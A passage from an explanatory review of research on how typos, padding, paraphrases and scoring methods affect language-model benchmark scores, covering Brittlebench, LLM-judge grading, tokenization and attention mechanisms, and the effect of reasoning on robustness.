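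Random noise did far less harm. When the researchers added ordinary misspellings and extra spaces to 872 sentences from film reviews, GPT-4's accuracy at telling positive from negative fell from 94.4% to 93.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 88.7% to 87.4%. Accuracy fell further, to 83.1% for GPT-4 and 63.1% for GPT-3.5, when software loosely rewrote the sentences in the style of the Bible. Some of that drop may come from the rewriting itself, which can blur whether a reviewer liked the film.

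### Brittlebench

These three studies tested models that are now long out of date. The broadest recent results come from Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues, March 2026, revised in October), which applies the changes by rule and doesn't select the ones that fool a particular model. Its main test covers two commercial and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. It also tests two of the open-weight models on HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, and on GSM8K's word problems.

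The table shows each model's average score on the original multiple-choice questions, without worked examples, and how many percentage points it lost to the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Original score | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
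| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and larger models lost only slightly less than small ones. The effect of padding varied much more. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score but lowered GPT-5's by less than a point. Paraphrasing lowered scores only slightly for every model except GPT-5.

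The table shows only the worst change in each group, so the results for single changes are more informative. A negative number means the score rose.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Short common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
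| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Line breaks at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Explanatory rewording | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase: words replaced | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase: sentence rearranged | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Paraphrase: free | −0.1 | 4.6 |

Claude's 6.5-point loss comes from runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, which few people would type. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points, even at Brittlebench's heavy default setting. Across all six word-level changes, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5.

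GPT-5's score fell by at least 3.5 points with every change except padding. Even adding spaces around punctuation had this effect, though it lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. It seems unlikely that a persona, a paraphrase and a few spaces would all lower a model's score by about the same amount. Some of the drop may come from a difference between the original run and the later ones that is unrelated to wording. Each wording was run only once, so the results can't rule this out.

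The differences between models are also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks to see how much the results depend on which ones were chosen. The 95% interval for the loss from word-level noise runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These ranges overlap so much that the table is weak evidence that noise lowers GPT-5's scores more than Claude's. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues say many evaluators use to save computing power, so its scores probably understate what it can do.

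### Starting scores that look too low

Some of Brittlebench's scores on the original questions are surprisingly low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% in the main test, below the open Qwen 3 32B, but 92.0% on the original questions in a separate analysis of the same six benchmarks. That analysis leaves out questions where the software failed to extract an answer, and probably gives more weight to the larger benchmarks. If extraction failures explain much of the gap and noisy prompts cause more of them, part of the measured drop in scores may come from grading.

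The GSM8K results raise the same doubt. In Brittlebench's setup, Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the original problems, whereas *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for it on a sample of 100. Adding a persona or similar text raised Llama's Brittlebench score by 11.8 points, and padding lowered Qwen 3 32B's from 65.1% to 20.5%. Because the setup loses so many correct answers even on unaltered problems, these swings may have more to do with the form of the reply than with arithmetic.

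On HumanEval, word-level changes to the prompts lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had often copied the damaged text into their programs. If the prompt splits the name "number" into "numbe r", for instance, a program that repeats the split will not run, even if its logic is right. It's debatable whether such a split preserves the prompt's meaning, since a person can still understand the task but "numbe r" isn't a valid name in code. The results suggest that pasting damaged code into a chatbot is risky, but they don't show that typos in an ordinary request would ruin the resulting program.

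### Do the rankings change?

Noise lowers some models' scores more than others', so it can change which model does better on a benchmark. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each change, and found that a single change altered the order in 63% of cases.

Most of these changes in ranking were small. In the tests without worked examples, the average rank correlation was 0.82 for typos, about what you'd get if three separate pairs of neighboring models traded places. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Some models start out less than two points apart, so they could also trade places by chance if the same test were repeated. Without such repeats, we don't know how many of the 63% are due to the wording.

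*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a small preliminary study, reports results for three models on legal questions with a typo in every fourth, third or second word. All three got worse, but by different amounts, perhaps enough to change their ranking. The paper also cites Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), who found that minor changes to a multiple-choice benchmark could move a model by as many as eight places on a leaderboard.

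The brittleness scores, drawn from the same data, show how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from changes of wording. The share is more than 25% for the commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight ones. It is over half for MMLU and GPQA, while on the other four benchmarks most of the variation comes from differences between items.

Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares to saturation. They argue that once models can answer most of the questions, they still differ mainly in how well they handle noise. This is plausible for MMLU. GPQA is much harder, especially for small open models, so guessing may be a better explanation there. A model that is guessing can easily switch from B to C when anything in the prompt changes.

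### Heavier and combined changes

Romanou and colleagues varied the number of changes to the prompts given to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, and found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated. Extra spaces and line breaks around the prompt made little difference even in large numbers, but many quotation marks caused sharp drops.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured the decline on four small open models and four benchmarks, changing one letter in each selected word. The models averaged 74% on clean text and less than 40% when 30% of the words had a typo. The decline also depended on the kind of error. With 10% of the words affected, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% on GSM8K when typos replaced letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent characters. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" left it at 84.0%.

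Errors made by speech recognition and scanning software may lower scores less than typos do. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K problems, replacing words with ones that sound alike, as a speech recognizer might, lowered the score from 95% to 93%. Typical scanning errors lowered it to 91%, and swapped characters lowered it to 79%. With so few problems, the drops of 2 and 4 points could be chance, but the 16-point drop is less likely to be.

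Romanou and colleagues also applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen 3 8B. The second change usually lowered accuracy further, and the worst pairs lowered it by up to about 45%. The order of the changes also mattered, because the second acts on text that the first has already altered. But this was one small model that is unusually sensitive to padding, so Claude and GPT-5 might lose much less accuracy.

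### Does reasoning protect a model?

A model that reasons before it answers might notice a typo and work out what the user meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

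Chain of thought made the model more accurate overall. Of 83,870 answers, it corrected 3,413 and made 1,454 correct ones wrong. But it reduced the drop in score by only 0.41 points, or about 15%. That reduction is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but few users would notice it.

The researchers suspect that reasoning helps only when the noise doesn't damage the reasoning too. They had GPT-5 rate each chain of thought from 0 to 100. The ratings were about two points lower for altered questions, and higher when the final answer was correct. The second result is less convincing because GPT-5 saw the correct answer, though not Claude's final answer, and may have given higher ratings to reasoning that was heading toward the correct one.

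The models in Brittlebench are no longer the newest, and its chain-of-thought test relied on prompting. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.4, with its built-in reasoning off or set to high. They used 100 items from each of four benchmarks and put a typo in 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean text | Neighboring keys | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
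| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to mistyped keys with high reasoning effort and 9.3 without reasoning. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lost 8.0. In this test, neither a newer model nor more reasoning clearly reduced the loss.

The evidence that reasoning makes models less robust is weaker. The gap between 14.7 and 9.3 points is about 22 answers out of 400, which is borderline for a sample of this size, although reasoning also made the drop larger for swapped characters. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tested models that use software tools, also found that reasoning models had lower robustness scores than models without reasoning in most scenarios. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise, and sometimes invented information that made it seem sensible.

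The typos used by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues can also change the correct answer, because their program, unlike MulTypo, sometimes alters numbers, and no reader could recover the originals. On GSM8K problems that the four small models had solved without typos, a swap that hit a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it hit only other text. The losses on arithmetic therefore overstate the effect of typos that don't change the problem, though 33% is still a lot. This flaw shouldn't favor either setting of GPT-5.4, so it probably doesn't explain why the model lost more with reasoning on.

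### Would people do better?

A drop of four or nine points is hard to judge without knowing how people would do on the same text. Neither Romanou and colleagues nor Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had people answer the altered questions. Brittlebench's annotators only checked that the questions were still answerable, and they had the originals beside them. That is much easier than solving a logic puzzle in which half the words may contain typos.

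People would probably lose some points too, if only because garbled text is tiring to read. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to Brittlebench's typos, which would be a real weakness if people lost none, but would make it about as robust as a human reader if they lost four. A fair comparison would give some people the clean questions and others the altered ones, and give everyone enough time to read carefully.

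## Is prompt sensitivity a fault of the models or of the scoring?

Prompt sensitivity is variation in a model's measured performance across prompts that ask for the same thing. A score can fall because the model's answers got worse, or because equally good answers came in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. By 2024 many researchers treated prompt sensitivity as a basic weakness of the models. In 2025 Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of it came from the scoring.

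### Colons, capitals and synonyms

The best-known evidence for the weakness comes from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models that are now long out of date. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a prompt, such as its capital letters, spaces and line breaks, or the marks between a label like "Passage" and the text after it. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks with several Llama 2 and Falcon models and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but the gap exceeded 70 points on several tasks. They also searched 320 layouts per task with two models that cost more to run, the biggest Llama 2 model and GPT-3.5. The largest gap was 88 points for the Llama 2 model and 56 points for GPT-3.5, whose median gap was 6.4 points.

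In one task, the model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved. It scored 4.3% when the labels "passage" and "answer" had colons after them and 82.6% when they didn't. The lower score is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the colons probably tilted the model's probabilities toward a label that was rarely correct.

Layout could also change which model looked better. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least two points in one layout, the other model led by at least two points in another layout 14% of the time.

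*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 hand-checked paraphrases of the instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording of the instruction and ninth with another.

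The T0pp example is an extreme case, since the researchers picked the two instructions whose rankings disagreed most. With about 175 paraphrases per task, there are more than 15,000 pairs to choose from, and each instruction was tried on only 100 items, so chance must have widened the difference. But chance can't explain all of the sensitivity to wording, since the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with large sets of paraphrases.

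A third group of studies reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five benchmarks and found both notably sensitive to the order. Alzahrani and colleagues also altered the rankings on a leaderboard through minor changes, including reordering the answers.

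### When a correct answer counts as wrong

Most of these scores came from simple automatic rules. Sclar and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5's reply began with the expected answer. For the open models, they mainly used log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers instead of checking a written reply. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most of their tasks.

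Their own results show that the choice of scoring rule matters. A single small change of layout, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they matched the beginning of the reply, but in only 11% when they compared probabilities.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* by running seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and comparing the usual automatic scores with those from an LLM judge. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

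The usual scoring methods can give wrong results. One of the templates asks the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point are a poor guide to which option it would go on to name. Text matching can also mis-score synonyms. One benchmark's rule gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the answer key has "50 years".

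The effect was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point, and the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

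Results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on the much harder GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations, such as 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but these include three commercial models missing from the log-likelihood results. Adding models that are clearly better than the rest makes any ranking look more stable.

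An LLM judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the scoring software could recognize when two differently written expressions were equal, and rankings were as stable with it as with the judge (0.96 for both). This was an easy test of prompt sensitivity, though, because the MATH templates differ mainly in their worked examples and in labels such as "Problem" and "Task".

To check whether newer models were simply less sensitive than those of 2023, Hua and colleagues also tested a small chat version of Llama 2, from the family in which Sclar and colleagues had found large gaps. When the judge scored its answers, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 and the average score rose from 37% to 56%. The older automatic scoring had evidently missed many correct answers.

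Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that the fault can lie in the scoring, in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both could learn the same facts. On an easier set of science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% under log-likelihood scoring. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The log-likelihood score here depends on the probability of an answer's exact words, so a model can lose points because it would have phrased the same fact differently.

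They then replaced each correct answer with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, and accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 points. Some of that gain is automatic, because several wordings of the correct answer were tried but only one of each wrong answer. In a fairer version that uses the best paraphrase of every option, the gaps between models trained on the same content mostly shrank to less than a point.

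Log-likelihood scoring therefore can't show how a chat model would respond to a user, and the large swings it produced in 2023 are poor evidence that chat models are fragile. Option-order effects are harder to blame on scoring. A model that writes "B" whatever the second option says is making a real mistake that any grader would see. Hua and colleagues' experiment doesn't address this problem, because all 12 of its templates list the options in the same order.

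### Stable averages, changing answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also took one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates and had three students check each answer against the key. The table shows how many questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
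| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

They read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But 27% of the questions, and almost half of those from GPQA Diamond, were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. People graded the answers, so no rigid matching rule was involved.

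A model's average score can stay nearly the same across templates even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 270 of them the model has a 50% chance of being right each time the template changes. The standard deviation of its score across templates would be √(270 × 0.25) / 1,000, or about 0.8 points. A small standard deviation therefore shows that no template is much better than the others overall, but not that the model gives the same answers under each one.

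The 27% also needs careful interpretation, because a question counts as changed even if only one of its 12 verdicts differs from the rest. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report implies that two random templates would give different verdicts on at most about 9% of the questions, or 16% on GPQA Diamond. But a question that the model always gets wrong counts as stable, which makes the result look better on SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 mini scored only 16% in a later test by another group.

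*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that test. Hua and colleagues had changed only the text around the questions. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions themselves, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and gave them to 13 models. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but verdicts on individual questions changed much more often. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both with the original wording and by majority verdict across all wordings of each problem. The two verdicts differed on 9.7% of the problems, but the score stayed the same because as many changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

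Other studies found similar instability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models six wordings of each multiple-choice question, and only a minority of the models consistently picked the same option. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting improvements and declines separately so they can't cancel out.

This largely fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that typos hurt scores more than paraphrases do. A model can give the same answer whether a prompt ends with "Response:" or "Final answer:" and still get a question wrong because it is full of typos. Both groups found that clean rewording barely changes most models' average scores, but both also found a lot of instability on GPQA.

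The results on padding are harder to reconcile. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, wrapping the prompt in a few quotation marks halved the score of Llama 3.1 8B. When an LLM judge graded a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on ARC-Challenge, its score varied by only about one point across Hua and colleagues' templates. These results don't contradict each other, because none of those templates wraps the whole prompt in quotation marks. But the scoring also differed, since Romanou and colleagues asked for a letter and used software to extract it. If the quotation marks mostly changed how the model phrased its reply, an LLM judge would recover many of the lost points. Regrading the saved replies with a judge would show whether this happened, without running the model again.

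### Can the judge be trusted?

An LLM judge replaces a rigid rule with a model that may itself be sensitive to wording. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study did well, but its task was fairly easy because it only had to compare a reply with a known answer. It agreed with the students almost perfectly on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, where Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was 0.67. The students agreed with each other about as little on NarrativeQA, so the lower agreement is at least partly due to the questions.

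On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores varied across templates with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it graded its own replies, but only 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini graded them. The other six models' figures hardly changed with the change of judge. Most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity on that benchmark may therefore have come from the grading, even with an LLM judge.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the verdicts of judge models depend on the wording of their instructions. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each version unchanged to see how often a judge disagreed with itself without any rewording. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 99% of the statements when the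 instruction was repeated and on 96% when it was reworded.

| Judge's task | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. After accounting for similarities between models from the same company, they could establish a practically important effect only for coherence and truth. Their sample included no OpenAI models.

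These losses don't undermine the main result of Hua and colleagues, who used the same judging instruction for all 12 templates of a benchmark. A poorly worded instruction might raise or lower every score, but it wouldn't by itself create differences between templates. Their judge was also given the correct answer, whereas the judges in *JudgeSense* had to decide whether a statement was true without it. The losses matter more when two laboratories compare scores obtained with different judging instructions.

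Prompt wording also matters when there is no answer key and a model judges the responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models choose between pairs of responses 20 times with each of two equivalent instructions. The majority choice was the same under both instructions for only eight of ten questions with one judge and seven of ten with the other, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. There is also no known method for writing a good instruction. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features of their wording, and none consistently made different judges agree more.

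### Repeating every wording

Hua and colleagues ran each template only once, so some of the changed verdicts in their human check could be due to chance, even though they used settings meant to make the output repeatable. To separate the possible causes, an experiment would need to run each of several wordings of a question several times and grade all the answers by meaning. If answers to different wordings then disagree clearly more often than repeated answers to the same wording, the model is sensitive to wording, and rigid scoring can't be the reason.

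*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this experiment. It appeared in October, from the group that had paraphrased questions in July, and tested four models on about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times. Several LLM judges graded the factual answers, and software that recognizes equivalent expressions graded the mathematical ones.

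In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right, so there were very few correct answers that a new wording could turn wrong.

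These runs deliberately included some randomness. Even with the most repeatable settings, answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for answers to different wordings. Chance could explain some of the changed verdicts in single-run studies, but probably not most of them.

A few of the paraphrases may have changed the question. In a separate check, people agreed with the automatic equivalence test on 97% to 98% of pairs. If the remaining 2% or 3% were all bad paraphrases, up to about 6% of comparisons between two wordings would include a bad paraphrase. That could explain a small difference, but not the gap of more than ten points for Qwen3 8B.

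This is good evidence that these models really are sensitive to the phrasing of a question, but it doesn't show that the huge swings reported in 2023 were real. It is also consistent with Hua and colleagues' findings about averages. In the wider study of more than 20 models, the models ranked in almost the same order whether they were compared by accuracy on the original wording or by average accuracy over all wordings.

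The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these was a frontier model by late 2026, so the size of the effect in the strongest models is unknown. The experiment also varied the questions but not the templates, and didn't grade the same replies with both rigid rules and a judge. Adding more wordings would not make up for the missing comparison of scoring methods. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* explains that averaging over wordings and repeated runs reduces random variation but does not reduce an error built into the scoring method.

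## Why do small changes alter answers, and what reduces the effect?

Grading doesn't explain all of the changed answers, so part of the cause must be how models process text. Researchers understand this best for typos, because a typo changes more than one letter of the model's input. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, and the model works only with those tokens.

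### From a typo to different tokens

A tokenizer may have a single token for "probable", for example. If someone types "probsble", the tokenizer might split it into "pro", "bs" and "ble", though the exact pieces vary between tokenizers. The one wrong letter then gives the model three tokens instead of one, in a sequence that was rare in its training data. Adding "um" to the sentence, by contrast, leaves the tokens of the other words unchanged.

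Researchers can also split "probable" into "prob" and "able" without changing the spelling, which separates the effect of the split from that of a wrong letter. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) applies this method to OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. As training went on, different splits of the same prompt produced increasingly similar internal states, except in the last layer, where the differences grew. The finished model could usually still identify the task, though its answers sometimes changed. An unusual split does some harm by itself, and a typo adds a second problem because the pieces no longer spell the word.

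*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random letter changes with deleted words. At the same rate, letter changes altered the token sequence four to ten times as much as deletions. This comparison overstates the difference, because one rate counts letters and the other counts words. At a rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing a changed letter but only a 10% chance of being deleted. The paper has more direct evidence that the tokenizer plays a role: models that shared a tokenizer responded more similarly to letter changes than models with different tokenizers, and a model that reads single characters stayed robust to them.

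### Is the model looking at the wrong words?

To process a token, a model draws on the tokens before it and gives each one a weight, a mechanism called attention. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, whose typo tests found large losses, measured how much of the weight went to damaged words in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, those words received between 17% of the weight (in Llama 3.1) and 53% (in Qwen3.5). Fillers such as "um" received less than 2.5%.

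To test whether this shift causes the wrong answers, they ran each model on clean and letter-swapped versions of 100 GSM8K problems. They then copied parts of the clean run into the letter-swapped run. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this restored. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

| Copied from the clean run | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
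| Attention weights | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content of the tokens | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |

Qwen3.5 had lost only 14 points, so a few answers can change its percentages a lot. In the other three models, copying both parts recovered about half or more of the loss, while correct attention to the wrong tokens did harm. When the researchers weakened attention to odd-looking tokens in Llama 3.1, its GSM8K score fell by up to 31 points. The model apparently needs the extra attention to identify damaged words, so that attention is not just a distraction.

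The effect of typos also depends on which words they change. In another test, the researchers swapped letters either in the part of a word problem needed for the answer or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Scores fell by 21 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, although attention shifted in both.

The evidence is mixed on whether typos lower scores by splitting words or simply by making prompts longer. On 500 problems, Llama 3.1 scored 64.2% with mistyped keys and 66.2% with harmless padding that made the prompt equally long, a difference of only ten answers. Swapped letters lowered its score by barely a point in this test, but by 28 points at the same typo rate in the main test. An analysis of 4,160 cases gives stronger evidence that splitting words matters. The more a typo had broken up the words, the more likely a right answer was to turn wrong, even after accounting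 for length.

### How far can an answer move?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. At each layer, a list of numbers called a hidden state represents the prompt. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt and h₁ the one for the altered prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line near one point, gives

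log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here p(y | h) is the probability of the next token y, and g is the gradient, which shows how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. It follows that

|change in log p| ≤ length of g × distance between h₀ and h₁

approximately. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 40 apart, for instance, the log probability can change by up to 2, which means the probability can rise or fall by a factor of about 7.

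This is only an upper bound, because the probability stays the same if the hidden state moves in a direction that doesn't affect y, no matter how far it moves. The linear approximation is reliable only for small movements, and in Llama 3.2 3B the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

Liu and Chu contrast this growth with an image classifier, in which the vectors for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. But Liu and Chu scaled those vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Some of the growth in the language model may come from hidden states getting longer in later layers.

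The tests covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. In most cases, typos shifted the model's hidden state the most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits the Brittlebench results.

They also copied the hidden state from one version of a prompt into the run of another. Doing this three quarters of the way through the layers of Qwen1.5-4B cut the average gap in the log probability of the correct answer from 2.49 to 0.73, which means a typical difference in probability fell from twelvefold to twofold. This supports their account only weakly, because copying part of one run into another is almost bound to make the two more alike.

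### A consistent push in one direction

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that random noise pushes many of a model's internal outputs more in one direction than another, so the effects don't cancel out on average. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an internal score is above zero. If a clean question scores 1 and its altered versions score −0.5 on average, the noise has shifted the average score by −1.5, and most of the altered versions get the answer "no".

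They derive a limit on how far an output can move. With a probability of at least 1 − φ, the change on all m prompts stays below

C + √(Vm / φ)

where C is the largest average shift and V the largest variance around it. Making the model's reactions less variable shrinks only the second term. If C is large, the answers can still change.

Knowing the shift may make it possible to correct it. If noise lowers every score by about 1.5, adding 1.5 restores most answers. But if it lowers the scores of "yes" questions and raises those of "no" questions, no single correction can help both.

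Zhou and colleagues tested base versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. They kept only tasks where the model did well on clean prompts and its score fell by more than 1% when noise was added, so their results don't show how common the problem is. Like the other two accounts, theirs requires access to a model's internals, and nobody has tested any of the three on a closed frontier model.

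### Why doesn't more reasoning solve it?

A chain of thought barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses in Brittlebench, and typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more with high reasoning effort than with none. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' results for each benchmark show where GPT-5.4's extra loss comes from. Each figure is the change in score, in percentage points, on 100 examples with a typo in 10% of the words.

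| Benchmark and typo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage), mistyped keys | −8 | −11 | −19 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks), mistyped keys | −14 | −16 | −8 |
| HellaSwag (how does the text continue?), mistyped keys | −6 | −6 | −23 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic), mistyped keys | −4 | −4 | −9 |
| BoolQ, swapped letters | −5 | −1 | −3 |
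| PIQA, swapped letters | 0 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag, swapped letters | −1 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K, swapped letters | −18 | −15 | −23 |

HellaSwag accounts for most of the extra loss from mistyped keys, while reasoning seems to have helped on PIQA. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. That would explain a larger loss on arithmetic, but it is less obvious why the difference is largest on HellaSwag, which tests how a short text continues. With 100 examples per benchmark, a difference of five or eight points could easily be chance.

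Reasoning can improve a model's answers to altered questions even when it makes the drop in accuracy larger. When GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it scored 42% on clean text and 40% on text with swapped letters. With a chain of thought, it scored 90% and 70%. The drop grew from 2 points to 20, but a user with a badly typed problem would be far better off with the chain of thought.

### Cleaning the text or asking several times

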